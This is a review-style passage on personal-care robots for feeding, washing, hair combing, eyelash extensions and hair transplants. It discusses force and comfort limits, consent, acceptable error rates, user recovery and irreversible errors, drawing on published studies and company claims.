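A feeding robot can't use a single force threshold to tell spasms, bites and tongue pushes apart, because a spasm and a bite may push equally hard. If it mistakes a spasm for a bite, it pulls the utensil out when it should move with the person. Mistaking a tongue push for a spasm is less serious, but the robot then doesn't retain where the person wanted the food, and they have to push it there again.

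The researchers trained the software on 3,072 contacts from six people without mobility limitations. Its F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections and is 1 for perfect performance, was 0.87 on people it hadn't encountered before. In a later, less controlled study, the score was 0.72, rising to 0.77 after further training on roughly ten examples of each contact type from each person. The drop is large for something so close to the teeth, and people with severe spasticity may differ even more from the training group.

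In that later study, 14 people without mobility limitations acted out tongue pushes and spasms. They preferred a robot that responded differently to each type of contact. A robot that kept heading for its target during a spasm pressed significantly harder, and people liked least a robot that treated every contact as a bite. The result is good evidence for matching the response to the contact. But the researchers gave the robot the correct contact type each time, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about a robot that sometimes got the type wrong.

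Thirteen care recipients then tried the complete system, and nine of them couldn't lean forward to take food from outside the mouth. They included a person who could bite only with the left molars and had a sensitive gag reflex, and another with strong bite and gag reflexes whose parents said, "When she moved her mouth, it moved with her." Participants rated the system as safe and comfortable, but one found it slightly too fast, another found it too slow, and a third said the spoon was too big.

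### Washing with a soft tool

Washing needs firmer and longer contact than feeding, because a light touch doesn't clean the skin. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that soaps, rinses and dries the forearm of a person lying in bed. It combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one to detect water, which can be nearly invisible on skin but is usually cooler. The robot washes and rinses with long, firm strokes, and pats the skin dry because rubbing can damage fragile skin.

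Scrubby, a robot's washing tool, has two plates joined by four soft springs, with a sponge on the lower plate. When the sponge meets the arm, the lower plate tilts and sinks to follow its shape. Braided wires keep the plate from sliding too far sideways. The robot also measures the force and tries to keep it at a chosen level, even if it must depart from the planned height. Its inexpensive force sensors can be noisy, and the springs soften the contact when the readings are wrong.

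Eleven people without mobility limitations and one woman or man of 45 with multiple sclerosis tried RABBIT.

The participants first watched a demonstration, and the team adjusted the robot's force once for anyone who found it uncomfortable. They rated the full wash 4.83 out of 5 for comfort and 4.33 for performance. The participant with multiple sclerosis lay with the palm facing down, a position the team hadn't prepared for, but the robot still completed all three tasks. This participant's main discomfort came from the soap and water left under the arm.

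One successful session is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that RABBIT would work for other people with severe impairments. RABBIT also plans each task from images taken beforehand, so Madan and colleagues say it needs better ways to respond to tremors. The single force adjustment is also a limitation, because pressure that feels pleasant on the first stroke may hurt after the tenth.

### When the robot touches several places at once

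A robot reaching across someone's body to wash the far arm may press its forearm against the person's stomach and shoulder. Easing the pressure on one place can increase it on another. *PrioriTouch* handles these conflicts by ranking the robot's goals, which include following the washing path and keeping the force on each body part below a comfort limit.

The controller meets the highest-ranked goal first. It then pursues the next goal using only movements that don't interfere with the first, and so on down the list. If the stomach ranks above the shoulder, the robot won't relieve the shoulder by pressing harder on the stomach. The robot may have little freedom of movement left for goals near the bottom, so the ranking effectively determines which comfort limit it exceeds first.

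The robot starts with a cautious ranking of goals based on a survey of 98 people, half of whom reported a disability, and then learns from the user's comments. If she says, "My stomach hurts a bit," it lowers the limit for her stomach and moves away from her. It then tries different rankings on a simulated copy of her body and returns when it has found a better one. The software builds each ranking one goal at a time, picking the goal with the highest score. The score combines the expected benefit of putting that goal next with a bonus for options it has little data on. Simulation lets the robot learn from unfamiliar options without exposing the user to the bad ones. The pauses for simulation averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the robot learned.

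People found it easier to describe discomfort in words than to request a change in newtons, and ten of 11 participants in a separate test preferred words. Eight people without visible mobility limitations then had the robot wipe coffee grounds off their arms and legs. Seven preferred *PrioriTouch* to a simpler method that gave priority to whichever contact exceeded its limit by the most. *PrioriTouch*'s comfort rating was only slightly higher, at 4.82 out of 5 against 4.65, while its rating for the task itself was 3.06 against 2.53. Participants may have preferred it partly because it cleaned better.

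### Why gentle contact can still be unwelcome

Force alone is an incomplete measure of comfort because pressure also depends on the area of contact. If the tips of a fork cover 2 square millimetres and a sponge covers 5,000, a push of 1 newton produces 2,500 times as much pressure under the fork. Comfort also depends on temperature, wetness, speed, duration and the part of the body touched. A cold sponge can be miserable at any force, and a light touch on the tongue can make someone gag.

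Limiting a robot's force does not settle whether a person permits its touch. In the robot-nurse experiment, people objected more to a wipe meant to comfort them than to an identical wipe meant to clean them, and a force sensor could not have detected why.

The comfort limits in *PrioriTouch* show how easily the two can become confused. The software calculates the limit for each body part as:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × acceptance ratio

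The acceptance ratio is the number of times survey participants selected a body part as acceptable to touch, divided by the number for the most often selected part. If a body part has a pain limit of 60 newtons and people selected it half as often as the most popular part, its comfort limit is 21 newtons. If they selected it one-twentieth as often, the limit is 2.1 newtons. People rarely selected the buttocks or genitals, but the formula allows some force there unless nobody selected them. This is a reasonable way to make accidental contact gentler, but a person who doesn't want a robot to touch her there hasn't consented to even a light touch.

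Designers should store permission separately from force limits, as a yes or no for each part of the body and each task. The robot has to check it before moving, because a force sensor detects a touch only after it has happened. The check also has to cover the robot's whole arm. In one simulated bed bath, the robot's arm touched seven regions of the body while it wiped the person's limbs. Someone who agrees to have her arm washed may not expect the robot to lean on her stomach, so the person setting it up should tell her. If she objects, the robot should wash that arm from the other side of the bed or leave it to a caregiver.

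## Setting an acceptable error rate and a way to recover

A feeding robot that never presses too hard can still miss the food, drop it or stop too far from the mouth. Most of these errors are recoverable, so developers don't have to eliminate them before the robot is used, but they must decide how many are acceptable and what the diner can do when one happens. Feeding researchers often cite 80% as a sufficient success rate for picking up food, but the figure goes back to a small 2020 study that reported a different number.

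### How many errors users said they would accept

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm that used a fork to feed pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. Another eight people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the arm.

In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the piece of fruit, the fork's entry angle, the angle at which the robot presented the food, and when it should approach. Three other versions each automated one of the last three choices. Participants tried each automated version once without an error and once with a staged error. The robot always recovered after one try.

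Participants in one study were asked what percentage of errors they would tolerate from a more autonomous robot during a meal. On average, they answered about 30% for picking up food and 25% for bringing it to the mouth. Nobody noticed the staged timing error, a five-second delay, so some errors may not matter to users.

These answers are weak evidence of what people would accept in daily life. Participants saw each error once, in a laboratory, with a quick recovery, and had to imagine a whole meal from that. Someone who doesn't mind one missed strawberry may mind the ninth, when her lunch is cold. The average also doesn't show how much people's limits differ. If half the users would accept 10% errors and the other half 50%, a robot that failed 30% of the time would match the average but be unacceptable to half of them.

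People's answers also depend on what they would do without the robot. One participant said that using it "totally beats going hungry", but going hungry is a low standard for comparison. The figure for transfer errors should be treated with particular caution. Participants had seen only staged errors, with an operator ready to stop the arm, so their answers don't amount to accepting a robot that jabs them in the cheek on one approach in four.

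### Where the 80% mark comes from

Accepting a 30% error rate means accepting a 70% success rate. Nanavati and colleagues explain in a footnote that they got 80% instead by obtaining the raw answers from the 2020 study and replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

A geometric mean can never be larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so if the acceptable success rates had an ordinary average of 70%, their geometric mean was at most 70%. The team must therefore have taken the geometric mean of the tolerated error rates, about 20%, and subtracted it from 100% to get about 80%.

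An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose one user tolerates 10% errors and another tolerates 40%.

| What is averaged | Calculation | Implied success mark |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, ordinary average | (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25% | 75% |
| Error rates, geometric mean | √(10 × 40) = 20% | 80% |
| Success rates, geometric mean | √(90 × 60) ≈ 73% | 73% |

If a third user refused to accept any errors, the geometric mean of the acceptable error rates would fall to zero, and the robot could never make an error.

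Jenamani and colleagues also describe 80% as sufficient and cite the 2020 paper, although that paper's findings don't include the figure. None of these studies gave people robots with different success rates to see which ones they kept using. Developers can still choose 80% as a target, but they can't conclude from these studies that a robot that reaches it is good enough.

### Six meals outside the laboratory

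Nanavati and colleagues tested their own robot with five participants and one of the disabled co-authors who had helped design it. Each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Four of the six never fed themselves without the robot. Users controlled it through a web app that let them pause the arm, send it back or repeat a step, but they couldn't steer it manually in this study.

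The researchers logged every off-nominal event, meaning anything that didn't go to plan with the user, the robot or the surroundings. The table's two problem columns exclude the failed pickups.

| User, and how they worked the app | Successful pickups | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Median time per bite | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, voice | 15 of 19 (79%) | 8 | 1 | 2 min 26 s | D |
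| Woman, stylus | 24 of 37 (65%) | 2 | 10 | 1 min 10 s | C |
| Man, stylus | 31 of 45 (69%) | 7 | 7 | 1 min | F |
| Man, touch | 30 of 34 (88%) | 22 | 3 | 1 min 10 s | A+ |
| Woman, touch | 23 of 29 (79%) | 5 | 1 | 1 min 15 s | B+ |
| Man, mouth joystick (co-author) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 3 | 2 | 1 min 41 s | A |
| All six | 137 of 182 (75%) | 47 | 24 | | |

The overall success rate of 75% would meet a 70% threshold but not an 80% one. Four users' meals reached 70%, and only one reached 80%.

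The robot's success rate at picking up food was a poor predictor of the grade users gave it. Three users for whom it succeeded 78% or 79% of the time gave it a D, a B+ and an A. The D came from a man who used voice control. He couldn't give commands while he was chewing or while anyone was talking, so each bite took almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Another user gave the robot an F. It missed almost a third of the time, so it had little to offer him when he already had a 3D-printed fork holder that could have picked up everything he ate that day.

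His overall rate of 69% is also misleading. The robot picked up only four strawberries in 17 attempts, because they were soft and slid off the fork, but it succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts at everything else. The woman with the lowest rate had a similar problem with pasta, which rolled away. Developers should therefore report results for each food, so that diners can avoid the ones the robot often fails to pick up.

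Users solved 47 of the 71 logged problems (66%) without a researcher. That total depends heavily on one man's phone, because 15 of his 22 problems were unwanted pop-ups or pages. The other users solved 25 of 46 (54%). The text of the paper also seems to have swapped two people's results. It says the man with voice control could resolve 16% of his problems and the woman with the stylus 88%, but the counts give 89% for him and 17% for her.

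A count of problems also gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. During one meal, the arm made a very large movement above the plate. A researcher pressed the emergency stop, but the press didn't register, and a colleague had to shut down the software. The team later replaced a worn adapter on the button. At home, that failure could have left the user without protection, yet it counts as one intervention, the same as nudging a crooked fork.

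Another user pressed the emergency stop by accident, and researchers had to restart the software for her. Someone who knows that stopping the robot will end her lunch may hesitate to stop it, so she needs a way to restart it herself.

### What a success rate means over a whole meal

If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected number of attempts is:

attempts = bites ÷ success rate

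The next table applies this to a meal of 30 bites. It assumes that each failed attempt wastes half a minute and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

| Success rate | Expected attempts | Failed attempts | Time lost | Chance that at least one bite fails three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 46.2 | 16.2 | 8 minutes | 73% |
| 80% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 4 minutes | 21% |
| 95% | 31.6 | 1.6 | 1 minute | 0.4% |

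The last column may matter most to the diner. Seven or eight misses spread over a meal are a nuisance, but three in a row on the same piece of chicken might make her give up on it.

Real failures also tend to cluster, because the cause is often still there on the next attempt. In *Study in Spoons*, Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues found this when they gave the same University of Washington robot a spoon and a bowl of pecans. The software treated all the pecans as one piece of food and aimed for the centre each time. The spoon dug a pit there, and later scoops came up almost empty. The researchers shook or refilled the bowl while filming, which most people who need the robot couldn't do. A retry button wouldn't have helped unless it also made the robot scoop somewhere else.

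The same formula gives a more worrying result for transfers. With 25% errors, the robot would have to approach the diner's face 40 times to deliver 30 bites, and ten of those approaches would fail. The robot did much better in the six meals, succeeding in 94% of transfers for one user and 100% for the others. Nanavati and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the robot stopped where the user could eat the bite. Under that definition, a fork that stops 10 cm short and a fork that pokes someone's cheek both count as failures. Developers should count them separately, because a diner can reasonably accept a fork that sometimes stops short but not one that ever pokes them.

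### Recovering during ten meals at home

The co-author with the mouth joystick then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, on some days in bed and on others in his wheelchair. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in five of the ten meals, and transferred at least 80% by itself in six. Transfer had been nearly perfect on campus, but windows, lamps and reflective surfaces at home made it harder for the software to find his face. At one point it misidentified reflections on his forehead as faces, so a caregiver put a cap on his head to stop the reflections.

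This time he could also steer the arm manually, and he used this in ways that the developers hadn't expected.

| Problem | What the user did |
|---|---|
| The arm had no permitted route to the food | Steered it to a different starting position, then let it continue by itself |
| The fork was off-centre above the food | Paused the arm and steered the rest of the way |
| The arm would have passed too close to his computer | Changed its resting position and tested the new route |
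| The software couldn't find his face reliably | Steered the fork to his mouth himself |

In the worst lighting, where he no longer trusted the face detection near his eyes, steering the fork to his mouth took many small movements and could be mentally tiring. He therefore adjusted the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork straight to his mouth. After that, each approach took only one button press.

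He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept failing and he could only watch. Instead, he called the experience "weirdly empowering", even though he expected a meal to take three times as long. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had moved him from depending on others at meals to needing someone on standby.

His success is good evidence that manual control can rescue a meal, but weaker evidence that most users would manage as well, because he had helped to design the robot and a researcher watched the software at every meal. He also understood the arm well enough to think of turning a single joint, which might never occur to a new owner.

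### FEAST and later trials

In FEAST's home trial, the robot succeeded in 106 of 122 pickups (87%) and 70 of 76 transfers (92%) over five meals, excluding a sixth that was only a protein shake. The pickup rate was higher than in the Washington cafeteria and offices, but the users and foods were different, and the FEAST team had chosen the meals partly to suit the robot, so the comparison doesn't show which robot is better.

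Researchers intervened 18 times, or three times per meal. Eight interventions involved the web page, mostly because a network fault kept blocking commands, and seven involved hardware.

Users sometimes found ingenious ways to recover from errors themselves. When the software didn't detect a failed transfer, the arm went back to the plate for more food with the last bite still on the fork. The users switched to manual control and told the robot to skewer an empty part of the plate. The fork came up with the same bite on it, and they could try the transfer again.

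Other repairs needed only a change of settings. The robot was supposed to withdraw the cup when the user nodded, but one user dipped her head as she leaned in to drink, and the cup moved away too soon, so she switched to a button. When she asked for the button to apply only to drinks, the language model applied it to the fork and the mouth wiper too. She found this out by asking the robot about its settings, then reworded her request until it did what she wanted.

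Recoveries like these depend on the user knowing what the robot is about to do and why. FEAST's users asked the researchers 20 questions over the six meals. They could have asked the robot many of these, but they could open the page for questions from only one screen. One user also said he couldn't look at his tablet while a tool was at his mouth, and suggested a small display on the gripper.

Later trials have moved to new settings but have so far provided little evidence on error rates. *RAF-HI* describes a robot that fed modified hospital meals to two inpatients on a spinal cord injury ward, using general-purpose AI models to identify the food. Such patients may be newly injured and have had little time to learn workarounds. Fairman's home trial of Obi had no malfunctions, but a robot can bring up an empty spoon without malfunctioning. The month-long Cornell trial could be more informative,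 especially if its researchers report how often the user gave up and asked a person for help.

### The case for more autonomy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant preference for more autonomy. Participants thought the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous robot they had tried earlier, but automating only one choice didn't reduce the effort. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real preference. It also favored the low-autonomy version, because the researchers tuned the robot so that users' own choices would work and staged errors only in the automated versions.

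The six people with the most severe impairments gave higher ratings on the questions about control, effort and daily use. The difference didn't depend significantly on which version they were rating, so they may have liked the robot more overall rather than wanted more autonomy. One of them, though, did want to give a single command and have the robot "decide everything else" except the speed.

The best argument for autonomy is the effort it can save. One participant, who had used a robot arm with no autonomous features, estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. An average trial in the study took a minute and a half. Even small inputs can be tiring. In the Washington study, the woman with the stylus had to pull herself sideways on her armrest to reach the top of her phone, and the man had to move his head around the fork to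 reach his joystick. For these users, pressing a confirmation button could be the hardest physical work of the meal, though an engineer may assume it takes almost no effort.

Fatigue also makes recovery less reliable. A diner who can steer the arm at the start of lunch may be too tired to do it 20 bites later, so the arm has to remain safe if she does nothing.

Automation can also create work for the user. One of FEAST's users set the robot to start the next bite after 100 seconds unless she told it otherwise. During a meal with company, she kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. She planned to set a much longer delay and expected to get better at choosing settings with practice.

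More sophisticated automation isn't always better. In Padmanabha and colleagues' test of WAFFLE, a robot that offered food every 45 seconds did as well during conversation as the one with wearable sensors, and 13 of 15 people found the fixed timing appropriate. The timer did much worse when people ate alone, satisfying only eight of the 15.

### The case for user control

Users need control because they often notice problems that the software doesn't detect, such as food still on the fork or a reflection that the robot has identified as a face. Both feeding teams had worked on their robots for years, but their users still encountered failures that nobody had planned for. Without manual control, those users would have had to wait for a person to help.

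Control also has value when nothing goes wrong, but pressing buttons doesn't always give a person control. One care recipient told Jenamani and colleagues in an interview that hitting a switch and then waiting for something to happen would make them feel they were no longer in control. Another wanted the robot to choose the bites at social meals so they could focus more on their companions.

The evidence favours automating the routine steps while letting the user take over at any point, rather than choosing one level of autonomy for the whole meal. A diner may be happy for the robot to choose the next piece of broccoli and still want to decide when the fork approaches her face. Her preference may also change between lunch and dinner, or as she gets tired.

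### When to retry and when to ask

One of the participants in the 2020 study suggested that the robot should work autonomously until it failed, and then ask how to proceed. For failures at the plate, a sensible version of this would be to let the robot retry once before asking. If attempts are independent, the chance that it has to ask is:

chance of asking = (1 − success rate)²

At 80% success, the robot would ask the diner about 4% of bites, or roughly one bite in a 30-bite meal. At 65%, it would ask about three or four bites per meal. With the strawberries, where only four of 17 attempts succeeded, it would ask about more than half. After the second such question, it should suggest another food or ask for someone to cut the strawberries differently, because repeating the same choices would annoy the diner.

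The robot should ask before retrying a movement near the face. During one of the six Washington meals, the man with voice control pressed "back" by mistake while the fork was at his mouth. The arm withdrew, and an automatic setting then sent it straight back to his face. The team fixed the fault after his meal. That setting lets the arm approach as soon as the camera finds a face at the expected distance, even if the person hasn't asked for food.

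FEAST's default is better. If the user doesn't respond for ten seconds, the robot picks up the next bite, but it doesn't approach until she confirms that she is ready and opens her mouth. If she is silent because she is choking, the robot will at worst pick up some food and hold it well away from her.

Developers should also record alarming movements as errors, even when the food arrives, because a robot can deliver food successfully and still be unacceptable to the person it feeds. Rainbolt and colleagues showed videos of the spoon-feeding robot to a man with quadriplegia who had used the earlier version with a fork. In some of the videos, the arm rose overhead on its way to the diner. He said he "would have kill-switched immediately".

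He also disliked a proposal to have the robot wipe the spoon on the bowl after every scoop. Wiping would reduce drips but slow down an already slow meal. The older system in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* had a separate wiping button, which the user pressed only when the spoon held too much food. This seems better, at least for someone who can easily press another button. For someone who can't, a guard under the spoon, which the man suggested, would catch the drips without extra input.

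### The caregiver's time

A missed bite delays the diner by half a minute, but an error she can't fix takes a caregiver away from something else. The Washington researchers intervened an average of four times per meal, and the FEAST researchers three times. Many of the causes were faults that engineers can repair, such as a loose fork or a lost connection. Until they do, a caregiver can't go shopping during lunch. The acceptable rate of errors that need another person's help should therefore be much lower than the acceptable rate of missed bites.

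Set-up also takes time. In the home trial in Washington, researchers prepared the robot, tried out some bites and cut the food before each meal, so the trial didn't measure how much time caregivers would have to spend on this. If setting up and cleaning a robot took 20 minutes, and feeding the person by hand also took 20, the robot would save the caregiver no time even if it never missed. The diner might still prefer the robot, but her caregiver would spend just as long on different work.

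One of the man's three caregivers said they sometimes had to feed him themselves because he was in a rush and there was no time to set up the robot. Another noticed that the robot could pick up her carrots but not her courgettes, and thought that after a few more meals she could prepare food that suited it better. The third thought it limited his diet too much.

The man had hoped to eat while he worked, but he had to pay attention to the robot. He enjoyed it most at dinner, when he had time. It handled pizza well, but he didn't expect to use it for every meal, because some foods he liked, such as ramen, would be difficult for it.

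## Guarding against mistakes that cannot be undone

A feeding robot can try again after it drops a carrot, so its developers can reasonably argue about whether 70% or 80% success is enough. A success rate means much less for a robot that cuts hair, because one cut that takes 10 cm off someone's fringe ruins the haircut, even after 99 good cuts. Designers therefore need to know how long the effects of each error last and who can repair them.

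### How long the damage lasts

The durations below are rough, and the errors are in order of how lasting the worst outcome can be.

| Error | How long the effect lasts | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bite | About half a minute | The robot or the user, by trying again |
| Painful comb stroke | Seconds to minutes | Nobody can take back the pain, but the user can stop the next stroke |
| Wrong haircut | Weeks to years, since hair grows about 1 cm a month | A hairdresser can even it out, but only time adds length |
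| Damaged lashes | Weeks to months, or for good if the follicle dies | A lash artist can remove extensions, but only growth replaces a lash |
| Cut skin | Days to weeks, sometimes with a permanent scar | The body, with a nurse's or doctor's help if the cut is deep |
| Eye injury | Days for a light scratch, for life if sight is lost | An eye doctor, and sometimes nobody |
| Choking | Minutes if someone clears the airway; otherwise brain damage or death | Whoever is close enough to act at once |

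Choking has the widest range of outcomes. Someone who coughs up a piece of potato may be eating again two minutes later, but brain damage can begin after about four minutes without oxygen. A feeding arm can't deliver back blows, and it may get in the way of someone who can, so choking is much more dangerous for a person eating alone than for one eating beside a caregiver.

Lasting effects also matter more to some people than to others. *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics* (Yoo, Dennler et al., 2024) points out that hair often becomes more important to people's self-esteem as they age, and that care homes and hospices rely largely on volunteers for hair care. A robot that could cut hair would be useful there, but a hospice resident may not live long enough for a bad haircut to grow out.

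### Combing wigs

Most published hair-care robots have worked on wigs. Dennler, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System*, mounted a wide-toothed comb on a lightweight robot arm of a kind that some wheelchair users already have. A camera finds the hair, and software works out which way it flows at each point in the picture. The user clicks where the comb should start, and the software draws a path from there in short steps:

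next point = current point + 6 × (cos θ, sin θ)

Here θ is the direction of the hair at the current point, and 6 is the length of each step in pixels. The path ends at the edge of the hair. The user then sees a preview of the arm's movement, and the arm combs only if she accepts it. If she doesn't, she picks another starting point.

To test the paths, the team showed 48 people computer-generated hairstyles with lines drawn through them. Participants rated each set of lines from −3 to 3.

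| Source of the paths | Able to brush the hair | Brush it effectively |
|---|---|---|
| Software that combs downwards | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Software that follows the hair's flow | 1.53 | 0.89 |
| A person | 1.70 | 1.22 |

Combing along the flow of the hair worked clearly better than combing straight down, although some participants thought the software followed waves too closely when a straighter stroke would have been enough.

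Another 30 people watched videos of the robot combing three tangled wigs and commented on each one. In 25 of the 90 comments, they said the hair ended up neater. In 15, they said the robot seemed to use too much force, often because the mannequin's head moved, and in six they called it gentle. Some people worried that the robot couldn't tell how hard it was pulling on a knot.

They had reason to worry, because a comb can concentrate its pull on very few hairs. The arm's measured force never exceeded 15 newtons, and most strokes peaked below 5, which Dennler and colleagues compare with the forces people use to shave or wipe their faces. If 500 hairs share 15 newtons evenly, each bears 0.03 newtons, but if a knot puts the whole load on 20 hairs, each bears 0.75 newtons, close to what a single hair can take before it snaps or comes out. The arm in the videos also followed its planned positions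 without limiting its force. The preview showed where the comb would go but not how hard it would pull, so it couldn't have warned the user about a painful stroke.

Also in 2021, engineers at MIT and Harvard gave a robot a soft brush with force sensors. The robot used a camera to estimate how curly the hair was and set the length of its strokes accordingly. This is closer to how people detangle hair, with short strokes near the ends before longer ones. The team tested the brush on wigs too, which can show whether a knot comes out but not whether the brushing hurts. Hairdressers often grip the hair above a knot so that the client's scalp doesn't feel the pull, but a robot with one arm can't do that while it holds the brush.

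The pandemic kept Dennler and colleagues from testing their robot in person, so their ratings are decent evidence that the paths look sensible but weak evidence that anyone would find the combing comfortable.

### Hair that the robot wasn't built for

A stroke that only tugs at straight hair can do lasting damage to curly hair. Dennler and colleagues didn't test very curly or sparse hair, and they note that combing very curly hair dry may damage its coils. Yoo and colleagues warn that a method designed for straight hair could damage curly hair permanently. Hair strands are dead and can't heal, so the damage lasts until they grow out or someone cuts them off. Growing out hair 30 cm long could take more than two years.

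Yoo and colleagues want robots to classify hair by physical properties such as thickness and curliness, without considering the user's race. The classification would determine which tools, forces and strokes the robot may use. They also want robots to learn culturally specific skills, such as using a hair pick or making dreadlocks. This seems right, and it would also help designers notice whose hair their robot can't yet handle safely.

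Their suggestion that a robot should refuse some requests, including hairstyles that would amount to cultural appropriation, is harder to accept. The robot would have to judge whether the client belongs to the culture in question, which is the kind of classification they warn against elsewhere in the paper. A robot that wrongly refused a disabled woman her own community's hairstyle would insult her, and she might have nobody else to style her hair.

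Yoo and colleagues planned to interview about 60 hair professionals, caregivers and people with limited mobility, but their paper reports no results from them.

### Cutting hair

There appear to be no controlled studies of robots cutting people's hair. The best-known haircutting robot is one that the American engineer Shane Wighton built in 2020 and used on himself for a YouTube video. His one haircut gives almost no evidence of how often such a machine would make mistakes on other people.

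There is a little more experience with robotic shaving. Henry Evans, who tried the two-armed feeding robot at home, has also used a robot to shave himself. Shaving is a much safer place to start than a haircut because an electric razor has a guard between the blades and the skin, and stubble grows back in a day or so.

### A robot that glues on eyelashes

Cosmetic companies have gone further than researchers in bringing robots close to people's eyes. LUUM, an American company, has a robot that applies eyelash extensions. *An AI Robot Gave Me Eyelash Extensions* (Stansbury, 2024) describes an appointment at its salon in Oakland, California. A lash artist discussed shape and length with Stansbury, washed her lashes and stuck pads above and below each eye, with barcodes to help the robot's cameras find the lashes. While Stansbury lay with her eyes closed, one robotic arm separated a natural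 lash and another dabbed glue on an extension and attached it. Blue light hardened the glue. The artist stayed throughout, then added five or six extensions by hand, including some at the inner corners of the eyes, which the robot had trouble reaching.

In November 2025, LUUM announced a redesigned robot that works on both eyes at once (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The company aimed to shorten a full set of lashes from 75 minutes to 33 and to put the robot in department stores and beauty shops by early 2026. *Would You Let a Robot Do Your Lashes?* (Marie Claire UK, 2026) reports a 50-minute appointment, so clients may not be getting the 33-minute version yet.

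The safety claims come from LUUM itself. In Beauty News Daily's *LUUM’s AI-Powered Lash Robot Gets an Upgrade*, the company's chief executive, Jo Lawson, says that the robot's body can't reach the client. Only very light wands without sharp edges can, and magnets hold them to the robot so that they come off on contact. Cameras monitor the client, and the robot pauses if she moves too much and resumes when she is still.

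The magnets are a good idea because a magnetic joint gives way above a certain force even if the camera or software has failed, much as a magnetic charging cable detaches from a laptop when somebody trips over it. But the joint limits only how hard a wand can push. A detached wand may still have wet glue on it, and uncured lash adhesive can injure the eye, sometimes permanently. The magnets also don't protect the 1 to 2% of people who, according to Stansbury, react badly to the adhesive.

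The automatic restart is more questionable, because the robot resumes whether the client has sneezed or wants to stop. Her eyes are closed and two wands are at her lashes, so she depends on the artist to hear her and switch it off.

Working on both eyes at once shortens the client's time under the machine, but the artist can no longer check the first eye before starting the second, as they could with the older robot. If the chosen length looks wrong, or the robot has glued neighbouring lashes together, both eyes may have the same problem. The artist could restore the check by stopping the robot after a few lashes on each side and showing the client a photograph.

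By late 2024, LUUM had applied more than 160,000 extensions, according to TIME's *Luum Precision Lash*. Eye injuries should be counted per client, though, and if a full set takes 200 extensions, 160,000 extensions amount to only 800 sets. The company has since reported thousands of sessions and high satisfaction, but it hasn't published an injury rate. One of the two lash experts Marie Claire UK consulted thought the robot must be safe partly because a department store wouldn't risk its reputation otherwise, but a retailer's confidence can't replace a count of injuries.

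### Nail polish and hair transplants

Manicure machines that only apply polish can be much safer because polish comes off with remover. Clockwork's robots, installed in some American shops, painted nails but didn't cut or file them, so the most likely error was a smear on the finger. Newer machines that also shape nails and treat cuticles need stronger safeguards because their tools touch living skin. A person with diabetes or poor circulation could get a serious infection from a nick that would be minor for most other people.

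Hair-transplant robots are at the other extreme. They remove tiny groups of hairs, called follicular units, from one part of the scalp for transplant into a bald area. A follicle that the needle destroys won't grow back, and each patient has a limited supply. A controlled study has tested this kind of robot on people.

ARTAS is a robotic arm that a doctor positions over the patient's head to remove hair for transplant. Cameras find the follicular units, and a needle cuts them out. Innolitics' *K103428* (2011) reproduces the study summary that the manufacturer submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Thirty-six men aged 30 to 59 had some hairs removed by the robot and others by hand. After nine months, similar numbers of transplanted hairs from each method had survived. There were no serious adverse events, and all the complications were mild, although the summary doesn't list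 them.

Thirty-six people are too few to rule out uncommon injuries. If nobody among *n* patients has a serious injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 8% here. *A Comparative Study on the Application of Robotic Hair Restoration Technology* likewise found no infections, excessive scarring or severe pain with either ARTAS or manual extraction. *Complications in follicular unit excision hair transplantation*, a review that isn't specific to robots, cites a larger series, in which 9.9% of 1,030 procedures had notable complications. It considers most complications of this surgery mild or temporary.

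The manufacturer acknowledged this in its annual report for 2018, available on Venus Concept's website, where it had to disclose risks to investors. It said that it had limited data on complications and success rates, and that long-term clinical data did not yet support the robot's safety and effectiveness. Companies list even unlikely risks in such reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this disclosure also described an actual gap in the evidence.

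ARTAS was cleared in 2011 only for men with straight black or brown hair, like the men in the study. It is sensible to limit any personal care robot to the kinds of people it has been tested on. A combing robot tested on straight wigs should come with a similar restriction.

A newer Chinese robot, HAIRO, works so fast that nobody could approve each cut. Its manufacturer, Puncture Robotic (2026), says it can process up to 2,400 follicles an hour and damages fewer than 7.5% of them under specified conditions. At full speed, that limit would still allow nearly 180 damaged follicles an hour. The patient has to decide beforehand, and the company offers him a simulated picture of the possible result. The picture could help him notice that he wants a different hairline, but it could also oversell the operation, since the company makes the robot too. A doctor should also show him some disappointing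 results.

### What clients sign and what regulators record

A client may have to sign a waiver before an ordinary eyelash appointment. By signing Holistic Glow Electrology and Wellness' *Lash Extension Liability Waiver*, she accepts all the risks of the service and releases the salon from liability, except for gross negligence or unlawful conduct. She also agrees to photographs of her lashes for marketing.

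That salon's form shows what a robot salon would need to change, but a person applies the lashes there, so the form isn't evidence of what LUUM's clients sign. The client should learn what makes the robot pause, what makes it start again and how to end the session while her eyes are closed. She should be able to refuse the photographs and keep the appointment. A signature that settles who pays for an injury doesn't make the injury less likely or show that she understood the risk.

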